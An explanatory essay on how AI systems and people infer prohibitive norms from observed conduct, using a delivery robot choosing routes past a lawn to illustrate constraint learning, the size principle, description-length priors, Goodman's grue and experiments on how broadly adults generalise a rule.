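# Should AI systems infer a few broad rules or many narrow ones from observed conduct?

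## What is a rule inferred from conduct, and what makes it broad or narrow?

Norm inference is working out what people forbid one another by watching how they behave. Machine-learning researchers work on it because nobody can list in advance everything that a household robot or a self-driving car must not do. Psychologists study how children and newcomers do it, and judges do something similar when they infer a rule from past decisions. In each case, the observed conduct is consistent with several rules that give different answers in cases nobody has seen yet, so the learner has to decide how far each prohibition extends.

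Take a delivery robot that has to reach the door of an office building. Ten routes lead there from the street, all equally short. Four cross a lawn and six are paved. The robot has recorded people walking to the door, and every one of them used one of the same three paved routes. At least four answers agree with the recordings:

- There is no rule. The walkers have habits, or like the shade, and the robot may go anywhere.
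- "Keep off this lawn." All six paved routes are open, including the three that nobody took.
- "Keep off all grass." At this door that comes to the same thing, but it also covers the verge across the street and the park behind the building.
- "Use only these three routes." Everything else is off limits, paved or not.

Some of the four make the recordings much less surprising than others do, but no recording contradicts any of them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call the problem ill-posed for this reason. Their example is one recorded path that any of three differently placed forbidden regions would explain.

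The candidate rules also differ in what they assume about conduct that nobody has tried. One default permits whatever nobody has forbidden, and the opposite default forbids whatever nobody has permitted. People switch readily between the two. In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) told 80 adults about a farm whose mice have just two rules, and asked how permissible it was for a mouse to enter a barn that neither rule mentioned. On a scale of 1 to 6, the average answer was 5.74 when both rules banned entering other barns and 1.93 when both rules permitted it. But the mice had a rule book and an older mouse to teach it, and a teacher who lists two permitted barns would presumably have listed a third if there were one. A robot that watches law-abiding walkers also sees only the equivalent of permissions, but the walkers aren't teaching, so their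 conduct would seem to give less support to the rule "use only these three routes".

### Norms, constraints and rewards

A norm is a standard of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow. This expectation separates a norm from a habit. If the walkers merely like the shade, nobody will mind when the robot cuts across the grass. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) propose that ordinary people distinguish norms from desires by treating norms as common to everyone in a setting and desires as belonging to individuals. Watching many different people therefore helps an observer identify a norm. One walker may avoid the lawn to protect her shoes, but that explanation becomes less likely when many strangers all avoid it.

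In machine learning, the counterpart of a prohibitive norm is a constraint, which is a set of states or actions that an agent must avoid whatever reward they would bring. A state is a situation the agent can be in, such as standing on a particular paving slab. A reward is the numerical score that the agent's behaviour is supposed to maximise. An agent delivering a parcel, for example, might lose a point for every second before the parcel arrives. A demonstration is one recorded stretch of behaviour from which the system learns, such as one person's walk to the door.

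The hypothesis space is the set of all rules the learner can consider. A robot with no concept of grass cannot infer "keep off all grass" however long it watches. The space also grows fast as possible rules are added. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) simulated a community of apple farmers and river cleaners and gave their learner 68 possible norms. Any combination of these might be in force, so there are about 3 × 10²⁰ possible rule sets.

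Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the older approach, infers the reward that an agent pursues from its behaviour. The usual reason for inferring prohibitions separately, rather than including them in the reward as things that people find unrewarding, is that the same prohibition can apply to many tasks. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a kitchen robot, which should not break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Prohibitions can also carry over from one agent to another, as a speed limit does. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a test in which researchers learned constraints from a simulated walking robot and imposed them on a differently shaped robot and on a copy of the walker with two legs disabled. Both new robots reached expert-level performance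 with constraints from the paper's method, but with constraints from two rival methods they obtained less reward than robots that ignored constraints altogether.

Liu and colleagues use an example to show why a penalty is a poor substitute for a constraint. Suppose the shortest path to a goal crosses a certain spot and earns 10, the next-shortest avoids the spot and earns 9, and the expert always takes the path worth 9. A learner can conclude that the spot is off limits, or that crossing it carries a penalty of, say, 1.5 points. Both conclusions reproduce the expert's behaviour. But where the detour earns only 8, the short path still earns 8.5 after the penalty, so an agent that learned the penalty crosses the spot, while an agent that learned the constraint still takes the detour.

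An advantage of penalties is that they take less data to learn. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared upper bounds on the data each approach needs. The bound for learning explicit constraints is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent puts on the future. At γ = 0.9, that factor is 100. But they also prove that learned constraints still protect when the old and new environments overlap in the critical places, whereas a change in rewards or in how the environment behaves can cancel a learned penalty.

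Ordinary IRL cannot learn some norms. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, simulated a care robot that should help a patient if and only if the patient's latest signal was consent. The right action depends on a signal the patient may have given many steps earlier, but standard IRL uses only the present state. In each of 500 trials, IRL chose the wrong action between 30% and 70% of the time. Defenders of IRL can reply that the designer should have included the patient's current wishes in the state. Kasenberg and colleagues answer that a designer who knows which parts of the history matter practically knows the norm already.

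The breadth of an inferred rule matters more when the learner treats the rule as absolute. A good enough reason to cross can outweigh a mistaken penalty, but a constraint holds "whatever reward", so one that is too broad stops the robot even when it is carrying heart medicine.

### Three measures of breadth

"Few and broad" against "many and narrow" sounds like a single choice. It actually runs together the number of rules, the reach of each one (how much conduct it forbids), and its description length, which is the number of bits needed to state it in a given language. These can come apart, as a few rule sets for the robot show:

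| Rule set | Number of rules | Routes forbidden here | Forbidden elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 of 10 | Nothing |
| Keep off this lawn | 1 | 4 of 10 | Nothing |
| Four bans, one for each lawn route | 4 | 4 of 10 | Nothing |
| Keep off all grass | 1 | 4 of 10 | Every other lawn, verge and park |
| Use only these three routes | 1 | 7 of 10 | Nothing |

Splitting the lawn rule into four bans quadruples the number of rules but forbids the same routes. "Keep off all grass" is if anything shorter than "keep off this lawn", because it doesn't identify a particular lawn, yet it forbids far more. "Don't move" is probably the shortest prohibition, and it forbids every route. A page of bans on particular routes at particular hours in particular weather can leave the robot almost entirely free.

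A rule's description length also depends on the language it is written in. If the robot's map consists of numbered squares and has no label for grass, "keep off this lawn" becomes a long list of squares. Kasenberg and colleagues write norms in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds next, always or eventually, and measure complexity by counting symbols. Their consent norm for the care robot takes fifteen symbols, not counting brackets, while "never give care" takes three. Yet from the patient's first signal onwards, each norm rules out exactly one of the robot's two actions at every step, so they have the same reach even though one is five times as long.

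Many narrow rules can together leave an agent little choice. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little built a learner that treats every unobserved action as forbidden, and tested it in a simulated supermarket. After 1,000 demonstrations of a shopper fetching a basket, it inferred that the shopper was obliged to take one specific action in 278 of the 349 floor positions it considered. Each obligation covers a single position, but together they remove all choice in about four-fifths of those positions. By comparison, the simulation itself checks for twelve norms, such as not shoplifting and not bumping into people. Scheutz and Little concede that what their learner treats as an obligation may simply be the best move available.

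Researchers who want simple rules have not all been minimising the same thing, either. In the constraint-learning work that Liu and colleagues survey, the "minimal" constraint is the one with the fewest forbidden combinations of state and action, which is a measure of reach. Kasenberg and colleagues prefer short formulas. Oldenburg and Tan give each candidate norm a low starting probability and multiply these together, so that each extra norm counts against a set whatever its reach. Their learner still picked up redundant rules, for instance the same kind of norm with the river's pollution threshold at both 30% and 40%. An argument that learners should favour simplicity says little about breadth until it is clear which of these quantities the learner is keeping small. (The legal debate over rules such as "55 miles an hour" and standards such as "reasonable speed" has the same ambiguity in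 it.)

### Fidelity, and two ways to lose it

The supermarket learner fits its demonstrations perfectly, since it forbids nothing it saw anyone do. But fit to the observed sample is only evidence of fidelity, which is how well an inferred rule set matches the norms actually in force, including in cases not yet seen.

Suppose the gardener at the office building has just reseeded the lawn, and everyone expects everyone else to keep off it. A robot that has inferred the rule "keep off all grass" will correctly avoid the lawn, but it will also refuse to cross the park where the office staff eat their lunch. Its rule is an overbroad prohibition because it forbids what the real norm forbids and also conduct that the real norm allows.

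"Use only these three routes" goes wrong in a different way. It allows only the routes people were recorded taking, but a route matters to the norm only if it crosses the grass. A prohibition is gerrymandered when it uses features irrelevant to the norm to separate the observed cases from the rest. This one is also too broad, because it forbids three harmless paved routes, but a gerrymandered rule can instead be too narrow. If the robot made all its recordings on weekdays, "keep off the lawn on weekdays" fits every one of them, but a robot following that rule would drive over the new seed on Saturday.

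Constraint learners infer overbroad rules by default. Kim and colleagues describe a common kind of algorithm in which the learner compares the expert with a simulated agent that tries a bit of everything, and is rewarded for each difference it can explain by a prohibition. It can explain all the differences at once by forbidding every state the expert never visited. The resulting rule, they write, forbids "*all untaken* rather than just *unsafe* behavior". Such a rule will probably work badly once the robot has a new task.

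### Where the evidence comes from

So far the robot has seen only compliant conduct, which shows a prohibition indirectly, through what people pass up. The evidence is strongest when they pass up something better. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses this idea to infer constraints from safe demonstrations alone. The system learns from the demonstrations how the robot's body and surroundings respond to its actions, then generates nearby paths that would have earned more reward than the expert's. An expert seeking reward would probably have taken those paths if they were allowed, so the system uses them as synthetic examples of forbidden conduct.

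The lawn is a harder case because all ten routes are equally short. No walker gave up a better route, so generating higher-reward paths would find nothing. The robot's only evidence is that nobody chose the grass, which is unlikely to be chance. Even if the lawn were a shortcut, the inference would depend on having the reward right, since a walker who values dry shoes gives up nothing by staying on the path.

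Agents can also comply with a rule by accident. Over 300 steps, Oldenburg and Tan's learner acquired most of the norms its neighbours followed (83% of them, when five were in force), but only 32% of the norms it acquired were real. When one norm was in force, only 6% were real. In one case, the learner inferred that moving about was forbidden whenever the river was more than 55% polluted. Its neighbours followed no such rule, but they never broke it because the cleaners kept the river from getting that polluted. Oldenburg and Tan call such rules "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions".

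A labelled violation is a recorded act together with a mark that it broke a norm, such as an entry in the caretaker's complaints book. It gives the learner a definite example of forbidden conduct, which compliant conduct never provides. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) points out that learning from violation signals works well where people regularly break norms and others openly punish them, but becomes difficult or impossible where nearly everyone complies. Without the label, the learner can't distinguish a violation from a permitted act.

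Tan and Ong's experiment shows people reasoning this way. They asked 200 Americans about Bailey, a diner with a tray to return, and about a pedestrian who drops crumpled paper in the street. When Bailey left without returning the tray, participants thought it less likely that a tray-return norm existed. If an onlooker then asked Bailey to take the tray back, their estimate rose again, and littering produced the same pattern. The onlooker's request is a sanction, which is an act of approval, disapproval or punishment by another person. Sanctions are weaker evidence than labels, since an onlooker may just dislike mess. Participants seem to have allowed for that, because a model with norms but no personal desires correlated with their answers at only 0.38 for trays and 0.46 for litter, while every model with both reached at least 0.83. For the trays, desires alone did surprisingly well, at 0.94.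 Oldenburg and Tan add that a sanction also gives people a motive to comply, so those who comply after one may only be avoiding trouble, without sharing any expectation.

Labels and sanctions alone don't show how broad a rule is. If the gardener shouts at someone on the lawn, there is probably a rule, but it could still be "this lawn", "all grass" or "only these three routes", because each forbids what the gardener shouted about. Seeing what people do without objection helps separate them. If someone walks up a fourth paved route in full view of the gardener and he says nothing, that is strong evidence against "only these three routes". A picnic in the park is likewise strong evidence against "all grass".

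## How do closeness of fit and simplicity pull against each other?

The robot outside the office building has its recordings and several rules that agree with all of them. To choose among the rules, it has to know how strongly each one predicts the recordings, and how much credit each deserves before any recordings come in. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, combines the two:

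P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / Σ P(D | h′) × P(h′)

Here h is a candidate rule set and D is the observed conduct. The prior, P(h), is the probability of the rule set before any evidence. The likelihood, P(D | h), is the probability of the observed conduct if that rule set were in force. The denominator sums over every candidate and is the same for all of them, so a learner can compare two rule sets by multiplying each one's prior by its likelihood. The likelihood measures fit, while simplicity usually enters through a parsimony prior, which gives a higher prior probability to rule sets with a short description or few members.

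Two rules can both be consistent with the observed walks but differ in likelihood. A rule that allows ten routes makes each particular walk less probable than a rule that allows three, and the difference compounds over many walks.

### The size principle works in two directions

Take violations first. Suppose the caretaker's complaints book is a random sample of forbidden walks, so that under a rule forbidding four routes each entry has probability 1/4. For n entries,

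likelihood = (1/size)ⁿ

where size is the number of cases the hypothesis covers. This gives the size principle: among hypotheses that fit the examples, the smallest gains most from each further example. Say the book has three entries, one for the first lawn route and two for the second. "Keep off these two routes" gives them a likelihood of (1/2)³, or 1 in 8. "Keep off this lawn" gives them (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. The narrower rule is already eight times ahead, because if the whole lawn were off limits it would be a bit of a coincidence that the gardener never caught anyone on the other half.

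Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, apply the same formula to the question of whom a rule binds. On their imaginary island live two groups, and the learner sees four islanders in ribbons, all from one group, and hears that each is breaking a rule. The rule may cover that group or everybody. If the group makes up a fifth of the island and the priors are equal, the narrow reading wins by 5⁴, or 625 to 1. If it makes up four-fifths, the odds are only about 2.4 to 1, since four examples from a large majority aren't much of a coincidence. But the narrow reading is ahead either way, so a learner with equal priors will never come to favour the broad rule from one group's violations, however many it sees. (The people who took part in the experiment extended the rule to everyone far more often than that.)

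The problem gets worse when the learner considers every logically possible set of cases and gives them all the same prior. The set containing only the recorded examples then scores highest. Partington and colleagues quote a warning from the psychologists Xu and Tenenbaum, who call this set "a hypothesis that calls for no generalization at all!" To generalise from violations, a learner has to favour some broader rules from the start.

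Compliant conduct reverses the direction, because the recorded walks are draws from the permitted routes. What matters is then the size of the permitted set, which is smallest under the widest prohibition. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive a general version. They assume that people choose a path with probability proportional to e^R, where R is the path's reward, so that better paths are likelier but no path is certain. Forbidding some paths spreads their probability over the rest, which makes every remaining path more probable. If all constraints have equal priors, the best one therefore rules out the most probability without ruling out any demonstrated path. For the office door, where all ten routes earn the same reward, their formula gives each walk a probability of one over the number of permitted routes.

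With flat priors, both robots memorise their evidence, but the one with the complaints book will drive almost anywhere, while the one with the recordings will drive almost nowhere.

### The lawn in bits

Multiplying small fractions is awkward, so we take base-2 logarithms and count in bits, where one bit is a factor of two in probability. With no rule, each recorded walk has probability 1/10, and this baseline scores 0. "Keep off this lawn" leaves six routes and raises the probability to 1/6, a gain of log₂(10/6) = 0.74 bits per walk. "Use only these three routes" raises it to 1/3, a gain of log₂(10/3) = 1.74 bits per walk.

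The prior works against these gains. Under a parsimony prior, each bit in a rule's description halves its starting probability. Suppose the robot's language has eight ready-made short rules, one of them "keep off this lawn", so that picking it out takes 3 bits. The language has no short way to say "only these three", and the robot has to list the seven banned routes one after another. Each entry picks one route out of ten, which makes 7 × log₂(10) = 23.3 bits. Subtracting the cost from the gains gives each rule's score:

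| Walks recorded | No rule | Keep off this lawn | Use only these three routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3.0 | −23.3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.7 | −14.6 |
| 14 | 0 | 7.3 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 0 | 11.7 | 11.5 |
| 21 | 0 | 12.5 | 13.2 |
| 40 | 0 | 26.5 | 46.2 |

The lawn rule becomes more probable than "no rule" at the fifth walk. The list starts 20.3 bits behind the lawn rule and gains exactly one bit on it with every walk, so it overtakes the lawn rule at the 21st. It is then less than twice as probable as the lawn rule, but by the 30th walk the odds in its favor are over 800 to 1. A more detailed rule is penalized for its length only once but gains from its better fit with every observation, so a parsimony prior can only delay the switch to it. The prior matters most when the learner has seen little.

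Complaints, unlike walks, favor the lawn rule. Suppose that just after the 21st walk the gardener shouts at someone on the grass. The lawn rule forbids four routes and the list forbids seven, so if violations are random draws from forbidden conduct, the lawn rule gains log₂(7/4) = 0.81 bits on the list, just enough to put it ahead again.

Knowing that the lawn was a shortcut would also help the robot somewhat. Suppose that without a rule each lawn route would be twice as popular as each paved one. "No rule" then gives each recorded walk a probability of 1/14, so the lawn rule gains 1.22 bits on it per walk and moves ahead at the third walk. But the list gains the same extra half-bit per walk, so it still overtakes the lawn rule at the 21st. Seeing people pass up something better is good evidence that a prohibition exists, but here it is no evidence about whether the prohibition extends to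 the three unused paved routes.

Walks to this door can't distinguish "keep off this lawn" from "keep off all grass" either, however many there are. Both rules leave the same six routes open here, so each walk adds 0.74 bits to both. If "keep off all grass" takes one bit less to state, it starts out twice as probable and is still twice as probable after 1,000 walks. The size principle checks a rule's reach only within the range of conduct that the learner observes. Beyond that range, the choice between rules depends on the prior. A preference for short rules is probably most dangerous to fidelity there, because the robot may see nothing that corrects it until it reaches the edge of the park.

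The table can also be read without reference to probability. Minimum description length, a method that goes back to the information theorist Jorma Rissanen, selects the rule that gives the shortest complete record, counting the bits for the rule and then the bits for the data given the rule. Each walk takes 3.3 bits to record with no rule, 2.6 with the lawn rule and 1.6 with the list. For 21 walks, the totals including the rule are 69.8 bits with no rule, 57.3 with the lawn rule and 56.5 with the list, so the list is ahead by the same 0.7 bits as in the table. On this reading, the conflict between fit and simplicity is about where to put the detail, since a shorter rule leaves more to record about each walk.

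### When the longer rule should win

Whether the robot should follow the list after 21 walks depends on why people used those three routes. There may be a real rule about routes, perhaps because the building's security staff have closed the other seven for a reason that doesn't show on any map. If all six paved routes were open and people picked among them at random, the chance that all 21 walks would use the same three is about 1 in 100,000. A robot that still followed only "keep off this lawn" would be ignoring that evidence to keep its rule short.

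Habit is harder to rule out. The hypothesis "People here use these three routes, though nobody would mind if they didn't" names the same routes as the ban, so it takes about as many bits to state, and it gives each walk the same probability of 1/3. Observing more walks therefore can't distinguish habit from a ban. The 21st walk supports a pattern confined to three routes, but it supports a norm only to the extent that such patterns usually come from norms, and people's routes to work seem unlikely to.

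The calculation hid this by counting prohibitions toward complexity but not habits. Sober (2002), in *What is the Problem of Simplicity?*, describes the same omission in an old argument about human motives. Psychological egoism, the view that people ultimately want only their own benefit, looks simpler than the view that they also care about others, since it needs one type of ultimate desire instead of two. But egoism also has to assume that whenever people help others, they believe it will benefit themselves, so it needs fewer types of desire but more beliefs. Similarly, "no rule" seems simpler only if we leave out the habit needed to explain why nobody ever takes the fourth paved route.

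The 1/size likelihood also assumes that each walk is an independent draw from the permitted routes. If the 21 recordings turn out to show three office workers, each taking a favourite route on seven mornings, the robot has something closer to three observations. Three observations give the lawn rule 2.2 bits of support, less than its complexity penalty of 3 bits, and give the list 5.2 bits, less than its penalty of 23.3, so "no rule" is still ahead.

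Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, illustrate the mistake with beer. Someone new to beer tries four, and all contain 4.5% or 4.6% alcohol. Treated as four random draws, they are strong evidence that every beer falls between 4% and 5%. But two of the four were the same brand, all were Australian, and there is a Belgian beer at 8.5%. Navarro and colleagues propose that the learner treat each observation as a genuine draw from the true set with probability θ, and as uninformative otherwise, so that n observations count as roughly θn. If half the robot's walks are genuine draws, the list needs 41 walks to overtake the lawn rule.

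At θ = 0, an observation rules out the hypotheses that contradict it and doesn't change the relative probabilities of the others. This is called weak sampling, and it would be the right assumption if the robot tried routes at random and noted which ones the gardener objected to. Because the robot would have picked the routes without regard to the rule, a run of paved routes without objections would no longer be a suspicious coincidence. The size of the surviving rules would stop mattering, and only the prior would distinguish them.

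### The same rule in a different language

So far the list has cost 23.3 bits, but that figure comes from a wasteful way of writing it. The same seven routes can go down in 5,040 different orders, and the code also has room for useless lists that name a route twice. There are only 120 ways to pick seven routes out of ten. If the robot numbers them from 1 to 120 and writes down the number, the rule takes log₂(120) = 6.9 bits. Other codes fall in between:

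| How the robot writes "use only these three routes" | Bits | Takes the lead at walk |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the seven banned routes | 23.3 | 21 |
| States how many routes are banned, then which set of that size | 10.4 | 8 |
| Lists the three permitted routes | 10.0 | 7 |
| Gives one number from 1 to 120 | 6.9 | 4 |

In the last row, the list wins at the fourth walk (provided all three routes have turned up by then), and the lawn rule never leads. The walks and the rule are the same as in the first row, but the map has no label for grass. The lawn rule must therefore be specified as one of the 210 ways to pick four routes out of ten, which takes 7.7 bits and makes it longer than the list.

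A competent engineer could remove the waste from the 23.3-bit code, but that wouldn't settle which rules should have short names. The 6.9-bit code is short because it assumes in advance that the rule bans exactly seven routes, and the 3-bit code for the lawn is short because someone decided to give lawns a word. Sober makes this point against description length as a general measure of simplicity, arguing that someone who stipulates a language must still give a reason for choosing it.

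### Grue, and the lawn on weekdays

If a robot has only weekday recordings, a parsimony prior normally keeps it from inferring the arbitrarily narrow rule "keep off the lawn on weekdays". The words "on weekdays" take extra bits to encode but don't improve the fit, because every weekday walk is exactly as probable under the simpler rule "keep off the lawn".

The philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" shows that which hypothesis looks simpler can depend on the language used to state it. Sober's version compares the hypothesis that all emeralds are green with the hypothesis that all emeralds are green until 2050 and blue after that. Every emerald so far fits both, and the first looks simpler because it involves no change of colour. But we can define "grue" as green before 2050 and blue afterwards, and "bleen" as blue before 2050 and green afterwards. The second hypothesis then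 becomes "all emeralds are grue", which is short and involves no change, while the first becomes "all emeralds are grue until 2050 and bleen after that" and now looks contrived.

The same can happen at the office door. Suppose a robot has the word "graving", which means grass on weekdays and paving at weekends, and the word "pavass", which means paving on weekdays and grass at weekends. It can fit all its weekday recordings with a very short rule, "keep off graving". But if it follows that rule on Saturday, it will avoid the paving and cross the newly seeded grass. To state the rule people actually follow, it would have to say "keep off graving on weekdays and pavass at weekends". Nobody would build such a robot on purpose, but one that learns its own categories from weekday footage might end up with some that no one can easily put into words.

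According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), learning by induction requires distinguishing projectible predicates, which are fit to carry over from observed cases to new ones, from predicates that aren't. Some philosophers base the distinction on natural kinds. Grass is a natural kind, with a common biology, and graving isn't. Nelson Goodman based it on entrenchment, meaning how often people have used a predicate in past predictions. They have used "green" in a great many and "grue" in hardly any. An obvious objection is that entrenchment describes human speech habits, and the color of emeralds doesn't depend on those.

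The boundary of a norm is arguably more likely than the boundary of a mineral's behaviour to fall where ordinary language already has a word, because people make norms and have to teach them to children and newcomers in words they already share. A parent could hardly teach a child to keep off graving. This helps a norm learner more than it would help a physicist, but it isn't a complete answer, since people keep to fairly exact norms about how close to stand to a stranger without having any word for the distance. Entrenchment also rules out only contrived categories like graving. It doesn't help choose between "keep off this lawn" and "keep off all grass", because "lawn", "grass", "path" and "route" are all thoroughly entrenched.

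### Priors from a grammar of rules

Once a designer has settled on a vocabulary, a grammar can supply the priors automatically. Noah Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) do this in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* for rules that sort objects by their features. In their grammar, a rule consists of alternatives joined by "or", and each alternative consists of conditions joined by "and". Each condition names a feature and a value. Building a rule means choosing the features and values, and deciding after each condition or alternative whether to add another. The rule's prior is the product of the probabilities of all these choices. Longer rules need more choices, so the prior falls roughly exponentially with the number of symbols. Taking the negative logarithm of the prior turns it back into a description length.

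Their worked example has nine objects, each with four yes-or-no features. Five belong to a category and four don't. The rule "feature 1 is absent" sorts seven of the nine correctly and has a prior probability of 1.7 × 10⁻³, or about 9 bits. The rule "features 1 and 3 are both absent, or features 2 and 4 are both absent" sorts all nine correctly, but its prior is 5.9 × 10⁻⁸, or about 24 bits. The simple rule therefore starts out nearly 29,000 times more probable.

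Whether the learner favors the simple rule or the exact one depends on how much it trusts its examples. Goodman and colleagues let any example be an outlier with probability e⁻ᵇ, so each object a rule gets wrong divides its likelihood by eᵇ instead of ruling it out. At b = 1, where the learner expects more than a third of examples to be outliers, the simple rule and another one-feature rule tie for most probable, at 0.234 each. At b = 6, where it expects about one outlier in 400, the exact rule leads with 0.059 against 0.027. Seeing the same nine objects six times has the same effect as raising b from 1 to 6.

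A norm learner needs to allow for some outliers. In Scobee and Sastry's method, the learner can infer a constraint only if every demonstration obeys it. One person who cuts across the grass because they are late for a meeting would permanently rule out "keep off this lawn", however many others had walked round. If the learner allows for outliers, that person counts against the rule by only a few bits. But the learner can then dismiss real evidence too. A robot that attributes the picnic in the park to a few badly behaved office workers will keep the rule "keep off all grass".

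The probabilities inside the grammar also affect how broad the inferred rules are. Goodman and colleagues point out that if the grammar nearly always stops after one alternative, but is about as likely to add a condition as to stop, then each "or" lowers a rule's prior probability more than each "and" does. In a prohibition, every "or" forbids something more and every "and" exempts something. Such a grammar would give "keep off anything that is grass and newly seeded" a higher prior than "keep off anything that is grass or a flowerbed". With the probabilities reversed, the learner would lean towards wide prohibitions, though it would still prefer simple rules. Goodman and colleagues avoid picking a setting by averaging over all of them, and the resulting prior is higher for rules that use the same feature twice than for rules that bring in a new one. If the exact rule above mentioned feature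 1 twice and left out feature 2, its prior would rise from 5.9 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷.

### What can justify a preference for short rules?

The best general defence of a parsimony prior is that it prevents errors from small samples. This defence doesn't depend on norms being simple. Suppose a rule gives the wrong answer in 10% of cases. The chance that it fits 50 independent cases whose right answers the learner can see is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If the learner considers only eight short rules, the chance that any rule this inaccurate fits all 50 cases is at most about 4%. With 120 rules, the limit is 62%. With ten million, the number of seven-route lists that can be written in the wasteful code, thousands of wrong rules may fit by luck. A short rule that fits is therefore more trustworthy than a long one that fits, because there were fewer short rules to try.

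This argument works for any small set of rules that the learner fixes before looking at the data, so "Keep off graving" could be one of the eight. It supports committing in advance to a short list, but doesn't determine which rules should be on it. The guarantee also covers only cases like the 50. If those all came from this door on weekdays, it doesn't extend to other doors or to weekends.

Sober gives a similar defence for the problem of drawing a curve through scattered points. A curve with more adjustable parameters, meaning numbers the scientist can set to suit the data, comes closer to the old points but often predicts new ones badly, because it has fitted the noise. How much simplicity should count is a separate question, and two standard formulas weight it differently. The Akaike criterion subtracts one unit from the natural log-likelihood for each parameter. The Bayesian information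 criterion subtracts half the natural logarithm of the number of observations for each parameter, which is 2.3 units at 100 observations and 3.5 at 1,000. Sober points out that the Akaike criterion estimates how well the best-fitting curve of a given type will predict new data, while the Bayesian criterion estimates how well curves of that type fit the existing data on average. For a robot that has to act in places it hasn't seen, prediction seems more relevant.

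A simpler hypothesis can also have the higher likelihood. Sober imagines two students looking out at a lake who both come to think there is a boat with a red sail. Under fairly mild assumptions, their agreement is more probable if they are looking at the same boat than if they are looking at different ones. A norm shared by many walkers is like the single boat. Suppose there is an even chance that a norm protects the lawn, and that people always stay off it if the norm exists and six times in ten if it doesn't. The probability that ten walkers all stay off is then 0.50. If instead each walker independently has an even chance of a private reason to avoid grass, the probability is 0.8¹⁰, or 0.11. The single norm makes the walks nearly five times as probable as ten private reasons do. But Sober adds that the simpler hypothesis may be less probable to begin with, because two people looking out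 at random over a lake with many boats are usually looking at different ones.

None of this shows that the norms in force are simple, and attempts to build that assumption into the prior have a poor record. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the statisticians Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed in 1921 that simpler equations should get higher priors, and Karl Popper objected that simpler theories are often less probable. Sober explains the objection using a straight line, which is a parabola with one coefficient set to zero. Whenever the straight-line hypothesis is true, the parabola hypothesis is also true, so the straight-line hypothesis can't be the more probable of the two.

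The objection also applies to the lawn example. If all grass is off limits, then this lawn is off limits, so "all grass is off limits" can't be more probable than "this lawn is off limits", even though it is the shorter rule. The usual solution is to make the hypotheses exclusive by comparing "all grass is off limits" with "only this lawn is off limits". A designer can then give the broad rule the higher prior without breaking any law of probability. But the designer needs a reason other than the rule's brevity to think that norms about grass more often cover every lawn than a single one.

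Sober thinks such reasons must come from facts about the subject at hand, and that a prior is well justified when it is based on how often things of that kind turn out one way or the other. For norms, someone could in principle visit a few hundred office buildings, ask which patches of grass people expect one another to keep off, and count how often the answer is all of them. Without a count like that, the 3 bits for the lawn rule are a guess, and so is any reduction for "all grass".

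## How broadly do people generalise a rule from a few violations?

People guess every day how broadly a rule applies, and an experiment can estimate the prior behind their guesses. Partington and colleagues did this with their imaginary island, which had about 100 inhabitants, called Hibbles and Glerks. Roughly a third of each group wore ribbons. The 480 adults in the study watched a video that singled out four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, with the comment "This is against the rule." They then judged whether other individuals, including a ribbon-wearer from the other group, were also breaking the rule, and repeated the task with hats. The experimenters varied the share of the population that belonged to the group in the video.

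If the video shows Glerks, and Glerks are a fifth of the island, with seven Glerks and 28 Hibbles wearing ribbons, the size principle favours the narrow reading by 5⁴, or 625, to 1. A learner with equal priors would then extend the rule to a Hibble in about 0.1% of judgments, but adults did so in 28%.

| Share of population in the sampled group | Evidence for the narrow reading | Unbiased learner extends the rule | Adults extended it | Prior odds needed for the wide reading |
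|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | 0.1% | 28% | 243 to 1 |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 6% | 39% | 10 to 1 |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 29% | 48% | 2.3 to 1 |
| 100% | None | 50% | 70% | 2.3 to 1 |

The last column shows the prior odds in favour of the wide reading that would produce the adults' answers under Bayes' rule. Extending the rule 28% of the time corresponds to odds of 0.39 to 1, and multiplying by 625 gives prior odds of 243 to 1. In the bottom row, only one group lived on the island, so the video gave no evidence about outsiders and the 70% reflects only the prior.

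### How strong is the lean towards wide rules?

Adults followed the statistics in one respect, since they extended the rule less often when the violations came from a smaller group. They also favoured the wide reading on every island, but how strongly is unclear, because a single prior can't be both 243 to 1 and 2.3 to 1.

A mixture of people fits the numbers better. Suppose that in 28% of judgments people take the rule to be about ribbons and ignore who is wearing them, and that in the rest they answer as an unbiased learner would. That predicts 28%, 32%, 49% and 64% for the four islands, fairly close to the adults' 28%, 39%, 48% and 70%. If this is right, a sizeable minority never considers the narrow reading, everyone else is unbiased, and hardly anyone has a 243-to-1 prior. We can't tell from averages which description is true.

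Careless clicking explains only some of the 28 percentage points. On the 20% island, adults applied the rule to another ribboned member of the sampled group about 90% of the time. If the other 10% were all wrong guesses between two options, about a fifth of the answers were guesses, because half of the guesses would be right by chance. Guessing would then account for 10 of the 28 points.

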